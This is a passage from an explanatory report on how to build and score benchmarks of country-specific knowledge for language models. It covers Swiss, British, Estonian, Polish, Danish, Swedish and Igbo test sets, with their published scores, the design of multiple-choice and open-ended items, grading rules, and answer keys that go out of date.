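Of the three examples, only the excommunication has some claim to be civic knowledge, as political history. The mountain is geography, and the benchmark itself counts population under geography too. The population of St. Sulpice is a statistic rather than civic knowledge by any ordinary definition, since residents can vote in local elections without knowing it and the figure is out of date within a year.

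There is still a case for asking about communes. Swiss communes have real power, including a say in who becomes a citizen, and a model that knows only federal institutions misses a large part of how the country works. But a question about who sets the local tax rate, or whether voters meet in an assembly or elect a parliament, would test that knowledge better. The population question mainly tests whether a model has memorised a rare number. A chatbot should look up such numbers, so a low score on these questions would be a weak reason to reject it.

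#### Scores on SwitzerlandQA

The table shows results for ten of the 16 pretrained models that Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared in 2025. A pretrained model has learned from text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into a chatbot, so the team checked which option each model assigned the highest probability rather than asking it to write an answer. Random guessing would score 25% on average. Global MMLU is the multilingual version of MMLU.

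| Model (year of release) | SwitzerlandQA | MMLU | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 72.7% | 83.3% | 77.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 72.0% | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 68.6% | 75.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 66.5% | 80.7% | 71.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 65.3% | 56.6% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 63.9% | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 62.4% | 71.9% | 57.4% |
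| Apertus 8B (2025) | 62.1% | 61.6% | 55.3% |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 60.2% | 65.2% | 58.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B (2024) | 52.5% | 60.5% | 41.1% |

The best model on Switzerland was Chinese and the next two were American. All ten are open models from 2024 and 2025, well behind the strongest models of December 2026.

The chatbot versions of Apertus did better, with 67.2% for the 70B model and 63.1% for the 8B. They scored higher than other fully open chatbots (those whose makers also publish the training data), such as OLMo 2 32B at 62.2% and EuroLLM-9B at 61.2%. Some of the 70B model's improvement may come from the test method, since the chatbots had to write out their answers.

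These results tables give only one percentage per model, which hides most of what the benchmark's design could reveal. A model could score 62% by answering well on federal institutions and guessing on communes, or by doing well in German and poorly in Romansh. A Swiss city choosing a chatbot would want separate scores for each topic and language.

The scores do help with the question that Danoliterate left open, whether a national test measures anything that a general one does not. Apertus 8B and OLMo 2 7B are almost level on MMLU, but Apertus is nearly ten points ahead on SwitzerlandQA. That lead may largely reflect Apertus's stronger language skills, because MMLU is in English and OLMo 2 was not designed to be multilingual. On Global MMLU, which has general questions in several languages, Apertus leads by 14 points.

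The other models' scores fit this explanation. Calculated from the published scores of all 16 models, the correlation of SwitzerlandQA with MMLU is 0.87, and with Global MMLU it is 0.92. The correlation with Global MMLU rises to 0.95 without the three models that scored below 50% on SwitzerlandQA, two of which were close to chance. A straight line fitted to the remaining 13 predicts each model's SwitzerlandQA score from its Global MMLU score to within about three points. Apertus 8B is one point above the line and Apertus 70B is two points below it. So in 2025 the Swiss model knew about as much about Switzerland as one would expect of any model with its general knowledge and languages.

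Hernández-Cano and colleagues list possible Swiss data in an appendix and state in the heading that they did not use it in pretraining. A Swiss team built the model under Swiss rules, but had not yet trained it on a special selection of Swiss text.

The high correlation between SwitzerlandQA and Global MMLU scores could arise even if knowledge of Switzerland is distinct from general knowledge. All these models were trained largely on the same web text, and those that retain more of it answer more questions correctly on every subject, including Switzerland. A better test would be to train a model on cantonal archives and see which scores change. If its SwitzerlandQA score rises while its Global MMLU score stays the same, the Swiss questions measure something separate from general knowledge.

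#### Apertus 1.5

Xu, Turki and colleagues described the next version, Apertus 1.5, in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (October 2026). They continued training the first models on more text and added images and audio. They report gains on nearly every benchmark, and that the 8B model outperforms other fully open models of its class on cultural benchmarks.

A higher score on general cultural benchmarks is weak evidence that a model knows more about Switzerland. Among the chatbots of 2025, Apertus 8B and OLMo 2 7B both scored 72.8% on the international benchmark CulturalBench, but on SwitzerlandQA, Apertus scored 63.1% and OLMo 47.2%.

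### EuroEval and Life in the UK

Citizenship questions have probably been used most widely in EuroEval (formerly ScandEval), the public comparison of models in European languages. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic evaluation, reports that EuroEval covered 18 languages by early 2026. For each language, EuroEval has official datasets, which it runs by default, and unofficial ones, which users can choose to run.

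In 2025, according to its release notes, EuroEval made a dataset called Life in the UK its official test of knowledge in English, and MMLU became unofficial. The change replaced a broad test that has an American slant with one about a single country. This was more surprising than replacing MMLU in Danish, since the English questions needed no translation.

Using the British test to represent English makes some sense in a European comparison, since a British ministry has little use for a score on the American bar exam. But the result is reported as knowledge in *English*, which is also an official language in Ireland, Malta and many countries outside Europe. An English-language model with thorough knowledge of Ireland but little of Britain would score poorly on the British test. This is less of a problem for Danish, where one test can represent both the language and the country without misleading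 many people.

The Danish counterpart is Saattrup Nielsen's collection of past papers. *DaKultur* (2025), a study in which Danish speakers judged models' answers, lists it as one of two "culturally-oriented" tasks in ScandEval, with a test of Danish proverbs as the other. EuroEval classifies the British questions as a test of knowledge. Readers who see only these labels could think the scores measure different abilities, even though both come from the same kind of exam.

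EuroEval still uses MMLU for languages where it has no such exam. The next release after the one that introduced Life in the UK added European Portuguese, with a machine-translated MMLU as its knowledge test. Spanish had received its own version of MMLU earlier that year, and *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* lists a machine-translated one for Icelandic. A model's "knowledge" scores in English and Portuguese are therefore not comparable, because the English test covers knowledge of Britain and the Portuguese test covers general knowledge with translated questions.

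Scores in the same column can also change for technical reasons. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and EuroEval used to cut them off after 8,192 tokens (pieces of words). Several models reached that limit before answering and returned a blank, so a low score might have reflected the limit rather than a lack of knowledge. In 2025, EuroEval raised the limit to 32,768. Around the same time, it blocked a version of the software that runs the models because that version made some scores artificially low. EuroEval now stores the versions of the main software with each result, and anyone who quotes one of its scores should give the EuroEval version along with the model and the date.

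## Taking questions from school exams, cultural canons and local people

A citizenship exam covers little of what people who grew up in a country know about it. To test more of that knowledge, evaluators have used school exams and an official list of great works, written their own questions, or asked residents to supply some.

### School exams

School exams share the main advantages of citizenship exams, and their questions can be harder, because pupils have studied the subject for years.

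#### Estonia

Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, used exam papers from 2003 to 2024, which they got as PDFs from the state's education board. They converted the papers to text, corrected the errors by hand and matched each question with its options and answer. This gave them 1,614 multiple-choice questions, each with 2 to 15 options, in seven subjects.

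Only part of this material is about Estonia. The largest subject, with 484 questions, is Estonian as a second language, which is mostly gap-filling and reading comprehension. Together with physics, chemistry and biology, it makes up at least half the set. One sample question, on whether identical twins are always the same sex, is not specific to Estonia. The other three subjects are history, geography and civic studies, and civic studies accounts for between 7% and 19% of the questions.

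The best commercial models of 2025 scored similarly on these exams. Claude Sonnet 3.7 came first with 90.5%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash with 90.0% and GPT-5, set to reason as little as possible, with 87.5%. Lillepalu and Alumäe also scanned the cards of an Estonian quiz board game to get 800 questions, mostly about Estonia, such as which island usually hosts the Nargen Opera's concerts. Scores varied much more on the quiz: Gemini 2.5 Pro got 88.9%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 81.6%, GPT-5 75.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.5%.

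The quiz also seems to measure knowledge of Estonia more directly than the exams do. SwitzerlandQA left open how training on local material would affect a model, but the results of three of the smaller models in the Estonian study provide some evidence.

| Model (year) | School exams | Quiz game |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 54.2% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with further training on Estonian data (2025) | 57.5% | 58.6% |
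| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 75.6% | 45.9% |

The Estonian training added 20 points on the quiz but only three on the exams. If it had mainly improved the model's command of the language, the exam score should have risen more, since the exams are in Estonian too. Gemma, a much larger Google model, scored 18 points higher than the Estonian-trained model on the exams but 13 points lower on the quiz.

Estonian speakers compared answers from 12 models, and models with higher exam scores tended to win a larger share of comparisons. The correlation was 0.86, the highest for any of the seven tasks in the benchmark. But 47 of the 57 prompts used in the comparisons were translations of general prompts on subjects such as writing and mathematics. The correlation is therefore evidence that the exams predict general usefulness in Estonian, and provides little evidence about knowledge of Estonia.

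#### Poland

*Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the 2023 to 2025 history papers of the Matura, Poland's school-leaving exam. The three papers have 112 short questions in total, which pupils answer using sources such as a chronicle, a map or a propaganda poster. Pupils then write an essay of at least 600 words. Each model answered every question three times, in Polish. The state exam board supplies a detailed marking scheme, and an experienced examiner checked the marks.

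Two models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.6% and 96.2%, while pupils averaged 44.1%. Even the weakest model, GPT-4o from 2024, did at least as well as 94% of pupils. The pupils had prepared for the exam, so this is a fairer comparison than the one between GPT-3 and Canadians who had never opened the study guide.

About half the questions concern Polish history and half the history of other countries, so the exam can show whether models know less about Poland. The two best models did about equally well on both, while the other six scored 2.3 to 10.8 points lower on Polish history. Grok 4, from 2025, got 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history.

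The Polish questions might be harder. Trzoss and colleagues don't compare pupils' scores on the two halves, but they list six questions that pupils found especially hard. At least three are about other countries: one on French kings, one on the saying "Paris is worth a mass", and one on German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. This is weak evidence that the gap comes from the models rather than the questions.

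Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with knowledge of Poland. One question gives two extracts from a chronicle and asks pupils which describes later events. Six of the eight models failed it on every attempt. According to Trzoss and colleagues, the models compared the contents of the extracts and ignored who was writing and when. A historian would want to test the skill of considering a text's author and date, but an evaluator measuring what a model knows about Poland would not want it in the score. Models also placed events from the communist period in the wrong order or the wrong years, which is closer to a gap in knowledge.

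The essays were almost useless for comparing models, because seven of the eight models got nearly full marks and the marking scheme gave little weight to what they argued. Some topics included a claim that the writer should dispute, such as that wars with Turkey were the main cause of Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, wrongly agreed with such claims two-thirds of the time. Across all the models, essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that argued the right side.

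#### What school exams miss

School exams cover what pupils are taught, which doesn't include how to register a car or appeal a tax bill. Old papers can also be out of date. The earliest Estonian papers date from 2003, before the country joined the European Union and adopted the euro, so any civics question on those subjects needs checking. The papers and answers are also usually online. Trzoss and colleagues can't rule out that models were trained on the Matura papers, although they note that scores on the oldest paper were not unusually high.

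### A state-approved canon

At the end of 2004, Denmark's culture minister, Brian Mikkelsen, commissioned an official list of the country's greatest works of art and culture. According to von Bonsdorff's *The Inertia of the Canon*, each panel of five experts had to choose twelve works in its field. The canon of 108 works was published as a book in 2006, and most Danish schools received a free copy. The booklet from Kulturministeriet, the culture ministry, says that seven committees worked on the list for nine months and that the oldest work is about 3,500 years old.

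For the Daisy benchmark, Nielsen and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, write five questions with short answers from the Danish Wikipedia page for each work. Where the canon lists several works as one entry, such as four revue songs, each work got its own questions. One native Danish speaker with a background in anthropology then checked all 741 question-answer pairs and corrected them where necessary. The canon's 108 works include twelve for children, which Nielsen and colleagues plan to add later, so Daisy probably covers no more than 96 of the official entries.

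Producing questions this way takes little work and covers subjects that a citizenship exam barely touches. But the questions have less authority than the list, because the experts decided which works were important, not which facts about them people should know. Some of Daisy's questions are about the dimensions of an artwork or the number of notes in a piece of music. Others are about things many Danes might know, such as who designed the Panton chair.

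#### What the scores mean

Nielsen and colleagues tested five models without access to Wikipedia and scored their answers by F1, a measure of word overlap. If an answer has *a* words, the key has *k* words, and they have *s* words in common, precision is *s*/*a* and recall is *s*/*k*. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*s* / (*a* + *k*)

An answer's F1 score is 1 if the answer is identical to the key and 0 if the two have no words in common. Each missing or extra word lowers the score, even if the answer is correct.

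The problem shows up with names, because the prompt for generating questions required full names, while the prompt for the models under test required the form that Danish texts normally use. The first prompt's example was Nikolaj Frederik Severin Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century Danish hymn writer whom Danish texts normally call "N.F.S. Grundtvig". If the key has the full name, the usual one matches a single word and scores 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33. A wrong answer can also score about 0.33. When GPT-OSS-120B had to name the author of the novel *Ditte Menneskebarn*, it gave Martin A. Hansen instead of Martin Andersen Nexø, which matches on the first name.

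Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, had the best average, at 0.27. Partial matches count and correct answers can lose points, so this doesn't mean it got 27% of the questions right. The other four models date from 2025. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.21, Mistral Small 3.1 0.20, Gemma 3 27B 0.19 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.11. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes reasoned for so long that Nielsen and colleagues discarded its answer.

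They argue that the low scores are informative because all five models had almost certainly trained on Danish Wikipedia, so the facts were probably in the training data and the models still couldn't recall them. That seems right for these five, but none was among the strongest models available. On the Estonian quiz, Llama 3.1 70B scored 54.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.9%, so a similar gap on Danish culture would not be surprising.

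Later results cover only small models, so they don't settle the matter. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) counted only answers that matched the key exactly. Their model, Mimir v1.5, got 12.3%, compared with 10.8% for Apertus 8B and 8.5% for Qwen 3.5 9B. Mimir has 1.78 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), about a fifth as many as Qwen. Its training data included questions and answers made from a Danish encyclopedia, which probably helped. The schneiderkamplab model page *DFM Mimir AWQ FP4* gives 12.5% for Munin-Apertus 8B, a Danish version of Apertus.

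#### Limits of the canon

The canon stops in 2006 and leaves out most of everyday life. People also disagreed about it from the start. In March 2006, Karen Klint, a member of parliament, asked what the minister would do about the public impression that the lists were complete and that they overshadowed the historic monuments at Jelling and Roskilde. Mikkelsen (2006), in *Spørgsmål nr. S 3249*, replied that the committees had set the limits of each field and chosen the works themselves. Reestorff's *Kulturpolitiske kanonkugler* treats the project as an expression of the government's view that globalisation threatened the nation.

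Daisy can still show whether a model knows the works in the canon, which might be useful to a museum or a school. Many countries have no such canon, so anyone building a similar test there would have to start from something like a school reading list.

### Questions written by researchers

Researchers who write their own questions can choose facts that no exam or canon covers. Two student assistants wrote the 1,293 questions in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025), mostly about the hosts of a popular Swedish radio programme. A different public figure presents each episode, and the students wrote roughly three questions for each host from 2018 to 2024. About a hundred other questions cover sports events, especially long-distance races. Each student checked the other's work, and every answer had to be easy to find with a quick web search in Swedish.

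The questions range from easy to very obscure. One asks which singing competition the artist Tusse represented Sweden in (Eurovision), and another asks what brand of bicycle a man named Stig Johansson rides in a particular race (Husqvarna). The obscure ones help test how far a model's knowledge extends, but few Swedes could answer them, so a wrong answer is a weak reason to reject a chatbot.

Kunz tested only open models of up to 27 billion parameters, and none got much more than a quarter of the questions right. The scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. Answering in Swedish, Gemma 3 27B scored 0% by exact match, about 10% by F1, and 25% by recall, which ignores extra words. Kunz relied mainly on recall, which can be too generous. Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, correctly described Sven-Göran Eriksson as a football coach and still earned the point after listing several teams he never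 coached.

The benchmark was more useful for studying the effects of adapting a model to a country. AI Sweden, a national AI centre, had trained Llama 3 8B further on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text. The adapted version correctly answered 134 Swedish questions that the original had missed, mainly about people little known abroad, such as television presenters. It also missed 92 that the original had got right, including where the Gothenburg half marathon starts. These losses can't be seen from the total score, which shows only a small gain.

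Celebrities and races are only a small part of what there is to know about Sweden, and the set has no questions about how the country is governed. Kunz chose those topics, but two students could just as well use the same method to write questions about municipal services. With more writers, such sets can also be much larger. *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian* (Mikhailov, Mæhlum and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 10,000 question-answer pairs that native speakers created in both written forms of Norwegian. Some test knowledge about Norway, and others test skills such as common-sense reasoning.

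### Questions from residents

Students and professors may not think of the questions that other people would ask. For *DaKultur*, Danish researchers built a website where anyone could write a prompt that required an understanding of Danish culture. Three models answered, and the participant accepted or rejected each answer. Over two months, 63 participants judged 1,038 answers, so there were only about 346 different prompts if each prompt got three answers. Five other Danish speakers then removed about one in twenty prompts because they had nothing to do with Denmark.

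The prompts cover many topics that no official source covers. People asked whether they could serve herring on French bread, what to pack for a Danish beach and how to ask a manager for a raise. Some prompts are practical questions about civic matters, such as how to get elected to a regional council. Food and traditions were the most popular topics.

All three models were versions of Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023. Participants accepted 42% of the answers from SnakModel, which had trained on a large amount of Danish text. They accepted 14% and 15% from the other two, whose only Danish training was on translated instructions and answers. Participants usually rejected answers because the content was wrong or incomplete, and almost never because of the language.

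SnakModel scored 71.9 on a set of Danish citizenship questions, and the other two scored 58.5 and 55.6. Both methods therefore ranked SnakModel first, though three models are too few to show that the methods generally agree. The gap between 71.9 and 42% is not surprising, because choosing the right option is easier than writing an answer that satisfies a Dane.

#### The complaint about mixed prompts

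Nielsen and colleagues object that these prompts mix different kinds of knowledge. They regard "Plan a cool day in Copenhagen with outdoor activities" as a request for practical advice. They think "What do Danes order at a café?" invites a stereotype, as does "What are Danish families like?", because Danish families differ by class, region and generation. Perhaps the best answer to the question about families would explain why it has no single answer, but a participant might reject that as unhelpful.

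The complaint is a good reason not to report one acceptance rate as a measure of cultural knowledge, but a weaker reason to discard the prompts, since people do ask chatbots to plan a day out. The researchers had already sorted the prompts into 12 topics, and could add labels for factual questions, requests for advice and questions that call for a generalisation. The three groups would need different marking, because only factual questions can have a fixed answer key.

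The lack of an answer key is a bigger practical problem. A participant's verdict applies only to the answer they read. Anyone testing a new model on the same prompts needs new judges or must first research and write the correct answers.

The participants were not typical of Denmark either. The researchers advertised mainly at universities and colleges, and people from the Copenhagen area were overrepresented. Men asked more about politics and geography, and women more about food and education, so recruiting different people would change the mix of topics. Participants mostly avoided politically and morally sensitive questions, even though they were anonymous, whereas a citizenship exam is guaranteed to include some questions about government.

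### Comparing the sources

The table compares these sources with citizenship exams. The cost entries are rough because most of the benchmark makers don't say what they spent.

| Source | Authority | Coverage | Cost | Risk of leaked answers | Whose view is built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship exams | High: the state sets the questions and the key | Institutions, history and official values | Very low | High: papers or whole question pools are online | The government's, as presented to newcomers |
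| School exams | High: an exam board supplies a marking scheme | The curriculum, including much that isn't about the country | Low for multiple choice, higher for written answers | High: old papers and answers are online | That of the people who set the curriculum |
| State-approved canon | High for the choice of works, low for the questions | Art, music, design and architecture up to a fixed date | Low if a model writes the questions | Medium: the facts are on Wikipedia, and the questions may be public too | That of experts the government appointed |
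| Questions by researchers | Depends on the writers and their sources | Whatever the writers choose | High: people write and check every item | Low until publication | The writers', who may all come from one university |
| Questions from residents | Low: no official key | Everyday life and practical matters, little politics | High: someone has to recruit people and judge or write the answers | Low until publication | That of whoever volunteers |

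The most authoritative sources also carry the highest risk of leaked answers. New questions avoid that problem at first, but no official has approved their answers. Test builders can partly make up for this by basing each answer on a law or a government website and recording the source.

### An example: 500 questions on a fixed budget

Suppose a builder wants 500 test questions about a small country, to help a ministry choose a chatbot for residents. The budget is a modest 120,000 Danish kroner, which pays for 400 hours of work at 300 kroner an hour. By comparison, Carlsbergfondet's *Compiling a Danish Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Selected Reasoning Capabilities* (2023) lists a grant of 804,553 kroner for a different Danish benchmark.

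The times below are assumptions. Cleaning an exam question and checking that its answer is still correct might take 10 minutes, or 15 if it comes from a school exam, because the builder also has to pick out the relevant questions. Writing a new question from a reliable source might take an hour. A resident's question might take an hour and a half, because someone has to collect it, make it precise and research the answer.

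At these rates, 500 citizenship questions would cost only 25,000 kroner, but they would mostly cover the contents of one booklet. Writing all 500 from scratch would cost 150,000, which is over budget. A mixture fits:

| Work | Items | Minutes per item | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship exam questions | 150 | 10 | 25 |
| School exam questions on civics and history | 100 | 15 | 25 |
| New questions by local writers about laws and public services | 150 | 60 | 150 |
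| Questions from residents | 100 | 90 | 150 |
| A second local person answers every item and compares with the key | 500 | 6 | 50 |
| **Total** | **500** | | **400** |

Half the questions come from exams but use only an eighth of the budget. The plan leaves out a cultural canon because residents are unlikely to ask a ministry about paintings. For a museum's chatbot, the builder could replace the exam questions with questions about well-known works.

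If one prompt in three leads to a question with a definite answer, the builder needs about 300 prompts to get the 100 questions from residents, which is close to the number *DaKultur* collected in two months. Recruiting through libraries and municipal offices as well as universities would bring in people who are more likely to use the ministry's services.

The builder should publish separate scores for the four groups of questions. For a model that scores 80%, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way on all 500 items, but about eight points on a group of 100. The group scores are therefore precise enough to reveal a large weakness, such as poor answers to residents' questions from a model that does well on the constitution.

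If the ministry halved the budget, the builder could make 250 questions with the same mixture of sources, or still make 500 by taking about 450 of them from exams. The larger set would have a margin of error of 3.5 points instead of 5. The smaller set would be more useful to this ministry because it would contain 125 questions from local writers and residents instead of 50.

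## Turning questions into test items: format, answer key and language

Most official questions need some rewriting before evaluators can use them to test a language model. An officer at a naturalisation interview knows the date and which state the applicant lives in, and can recognise a right answer in unusual words, but a marking program can use only the information the evaluator wrote into the item.

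### From an oral question to multiple choice

Item 100 on the American list is "Name one war fought by the United States in the 1900s." The USCIS key accepts World War I, World War II, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War. To make a four-option item, an evaluator picks one of these as the right option, say the Korean War, leaves out the other four, and writes three wrong options.

USCIS once proposed making the whole civics test multiple choice. *The U.S. citizenship test is changing. Here's why some advocates are concerned* (Ahmed, 2023) reports a disagreement about whether the change would make the test harder. Bill Bliss, a textbook author, used this same question as an example, with the Civil War, the Mexican-American War and the Spanish-American War as wrong options. He thought the question had become harder, because applicants could no longer memorise just one war and would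 have to know all five. The Center for Immigration Studies, which argues for less immigration, thought the new format would be easier because it shows applicants the answer.

Either side could be right, depending on the wrong options. Bliss's three wrong options are fairly hard to rule out, because all of them are accepted answers to item 91, where the task is to name a war of the 1800s. The table compares them with two other sets.

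| Wrong options next to "Korean War" | What a model has to know |
|---|---|
| Trojan War, Hundred Years' War, Wars of the Roses | The United States did not exist yet |
| Civil War, Mexican-American War, Spanish-American War | Which century each American war belongs to |
| Spanish-American War, Falklands War, War in Afghanistan | Which countries fought, and dates close to 1900 and 2000 |

The strongest models of December 2026 would presumably get all three versions right, but a small model might get only the first right. Over a whole test, weak wrong options can raise a score considerably. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest averages 70%. If it can always rule out two of the wrong options, it averages 80% with the same knowledge.

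A wrong option also has to be false, not just absent from the answer key. The Philippine-American War isn't among the five accepted answers, but it lasted until 1902, so a model that chose it would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

A popular misconception makes a very effective wrong option for human test takers. Only 36% of Americans passed a multiple-choice survey based on the citizenship test, according to the Institute for Citizens & Scholars' *National Survey Finds Just 1 in 3 Americans Would Pass Citizenship Test* (2018). Asked what Benjamin Franklin was famous for, 24% chose the right answer and 37% chose inventing the light bulb (Jacobs, 2018). Nearly four in ten made the same mistake in a follow-up survey of 41,000 adults, described in Axios' *A majority in every state but Vermont would fail a test* (2019). The official oral question is much easier, since "inventor" is enough.

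The light bulb might not fool a language model, because many web pages credit it to Edison. Test builders can run a few models and count how often they choose each wrong option, since an option that no model picks doesn't make the item harder.

Some questions lose most of their content when converted to multiple choice. Item 81 asks for five of the 13 original states. If it is reworded as "Which of these was one of the 13 original states?", the model only has to pick one state from a list instead of producing five. An evaluator who wants to keep the original difficulty should leave such an item open-ended.

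### Writing a grading rule for open-ended questions

Under USCIS's *Test Scoring Guidelines* for an older version of the test, officers pass an applicant on a question for a correct answer or "an alternative phrasing of the correct answer", and fail the applicant for a wrong answer or none. USCIS kept the wording about alternative phrasing in its *Civics Educational Requirement for Purposes of Naturalization* (2020). Words in parentheses in the answer key are optional, as the immigrant information site USAHello explains in *U.S. Citizenship test questions & answers*, so "Jefferson" is enough for "(Thomas) Jefferson".

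Officers can apply this rule with common sense. A marking program, or a second model that acts as the marker, needs more detailed instructions. For the question about wars, they might produce these marks:

| Answer | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Second World War | Right | Another name for an accepted answer |
| Desert Storm | Right | The American name for the main operation of the Gulf War |
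| The Philippine-American War | Right | True, though not in the key; the evaluator adds it |
| The War in Afghanistan | Wrong | It began in 2001 |
| The Korean War and the Spanish-American War | Wrong | The second war ended in 1898 |

The last mark is debatable, since the answer includes an accepted war. But if the rule ignored extra wrong answers, a model could get the point by listing as many wars as possible. The lenient scoring in the Swedish benchmark had the same weakness.

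The question's wording is also ambiguous, because "the 1900s" can mean the century or only the years 1900 to 1909. The official list puts the question under the heading "Recent American History", which makes the meaning fairly clear, but a model may be given the question without the heading. Changing the phrase to "between 1900 and 1999" removes the ambiguity.

### CAB-Igbo: the same questions in both formats

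In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked every question in both formats to measure how much the format matters. Roughly 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. The team's October 2026 benchmark, CAB-Igbo, has 296 questions about family, religion, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette, such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. Native speakers checked all the questions, and the team revised or removed any they could not agree on.

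Each question exists in English and in Igbo. In one format, the model chooses from four options, and in the other it explains the answer in two to four sentences. Each wrong option reflects one of four kinds of misunderstanding, so a wrong choice suggests what the model misunderstood. Of the 888 wrong options, 292 apply Western assumptions, 256 describe only the surface of a custom, 174 substitute a Yoruba or Hausa practice, and 166 generalise about Africa.

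The team tested eight models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. An Igbo linguist marked the models' explanations for 59 of the questions. On these questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from 2025, chose the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0% of the time. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the right option 87.0% of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 2.3% of the time. None of the other six gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time. Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple choice can make pattern-matching look like understanding, because a model can pick the option that sounds most Igbo without being able to say what the custom means.

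The gap is too large to dismiss, but part of it probably comes from wrong options that were easy to reject. When everything was in English, seven of the eight models chose the right option more than 96% of the time, including Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The eighth, GPT-OSS 20B, scored lower mainly because it often reached its length limit before answering. One question is about a proverb on sharing within the extended family, and one of its wrong options recommends equal portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A model can reject that option with almost no knowledge of Igbo culture. With more plausible wrong options, the multiple-choice scores would have been lower and the gap smaller.

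The marking is also uncertain. The linguist gave each explanation 2 points for accuracy if it was fully correct, 1 if it was partly correct and 0 if it was wrong. The published averages imply that GPT-4o mini got 0 for about 170 of its 177 explanations, so counting partly correct answers would barely change the result. But the linguist also scored each explanation for richness, and the two scores were identical for every answer. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer can't be rich. That doesn't explain why no answer was accurate but brief, so the linguist may not have judged the two qualities separately.

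Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the other seven models' explanations. It gave them an average of 0.57 out of 2 for accuracy, while the linguist gave 0.05. The team takes this as evidence that automated judges are too lenient about cultural content. They may well be right, but a strict linguist would produce the same pattern. To settle it, a second Igbo speaker would have to mark the answers, which the team plans to arrange for 100 to 200 items.

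### Answers that expire or vary by place

USCIS leaves the names of current office-holders out of its printed list and publishes them on a web page. USCIS's *Check for Test Updates*, archived in December 2020, lists Donald Trump as president, Mike Pence as vice president and Nancy Pelosi as Speaker of the House. *Civics Test Updates* (2026), a study sheet for New Jersey's 12th congressional district revised on 13 April 2026, also lists Trump as president. A benchmark with the 2020 key would have marked "Joe Biden" wrong throughout Biden's four years in office. After that, the key would have been correct again by coincidence, and a model that had learned nothing since 2020 would get the item right.

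The New Jersey sheet accepts Cory Booker or Andy Kim as "one of your state's U.S. Senators". Both answers are wrong in the other 49 states, and a resident of Washington, D.C., should answer that D.C. has no senators.

Keys also change for other reasons. USAHello lists several differences between the 2020 and 2025 versions, such as the addition of appointing judges to the accepted powers of the president. The 2025 key also includes "Secretary of War (Defense)" as a cabinet position. Older training data would contain only the title "Secretary of Defense", so the grading rule should accept both. Some keys are also politically disputed, and regular review can't resolve that.

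The simplest fix is to put the date and place in the question: "Name one person who represented New Jersey in the US Senate on 13 April 2026." The answer never expires, but the question no longer tests whether a model knows who holds the office today. For questions that test current knowledge, each item should include the date when someone last checked the key, the jurisdiction where the answer holds, and a review interval. An item that is overdue for review should not count towards the score until someone has checked it. The intervals below are suggestions.

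| Item | Jurisdiction | What could change the key | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the vice president | United States | Election, resignation or death | Monthly |
| Name of a senator | New Jersey | Election, resignation or death | Monthly |
| Number of voting members of the House | United States | A new law | Yearly |
| Capital of the state | New Jersey | Almost nothing | Every five years |
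| A war fought between 1900 and 1999 | United States | Someone points out a missing war | Every five years, or after a complaint |

Test items need extra reviews when scheduled events could change their answers. The U.S. Congress elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027, so any item about a representative or the Speaker needs checking then, even if someone checked it in December.

### Closed-book testing and web search

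In a closed-book test, the model answers without web search or supplied documents, so the score reflects what it learned in training and can recall. With search, the score also depends on whether the model searches for the right thing, picks a reliable page and reports it accurately. Search can help a model that learned little about New Jersey do well, but it can also lead one that learned a lot to do badly if it uses an outdated page, such as the archived list from 2020.

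A developer who wants to know whether adding a library's newspapers to the training data helped should test the model closed-book, because search could hide the difference. A ministry choosing a chatbot should test it with the same settings residents will use, including search if they will use it.

Official citizenship questions work poorly in a test that lets the model search the web, because the model can find the published list and copy the answers. The evaluator can block the pages that contain the list, or write new questions that require the same facts. For example, "I live in Puerto Rico. Which senators can I write to?" depends on the same rule as the official question about senators, but the model has to work out that Puerto Rico has none.

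It often helps to run both tests on the same items and compare the results item by item. If a model fails an item closed-book but passes it with search, the gap in its memory may not matter to users. If it passes closed-book but fails with search, a bad page probably misled it, and the developer should check which pages it opened. The evaluator should also record the search date, since the same search may find different pages a month later.

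### The language of the prompt

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about Greece correctly in English and 70% in Greek. It may seem to know less about Greece when it works in Greek. But it might know the same facts in both languages and simply misread more of the Greek questions. (The prompt language can also affect the political tone of an answer, which a score for factual knowledge doesn't capture.)

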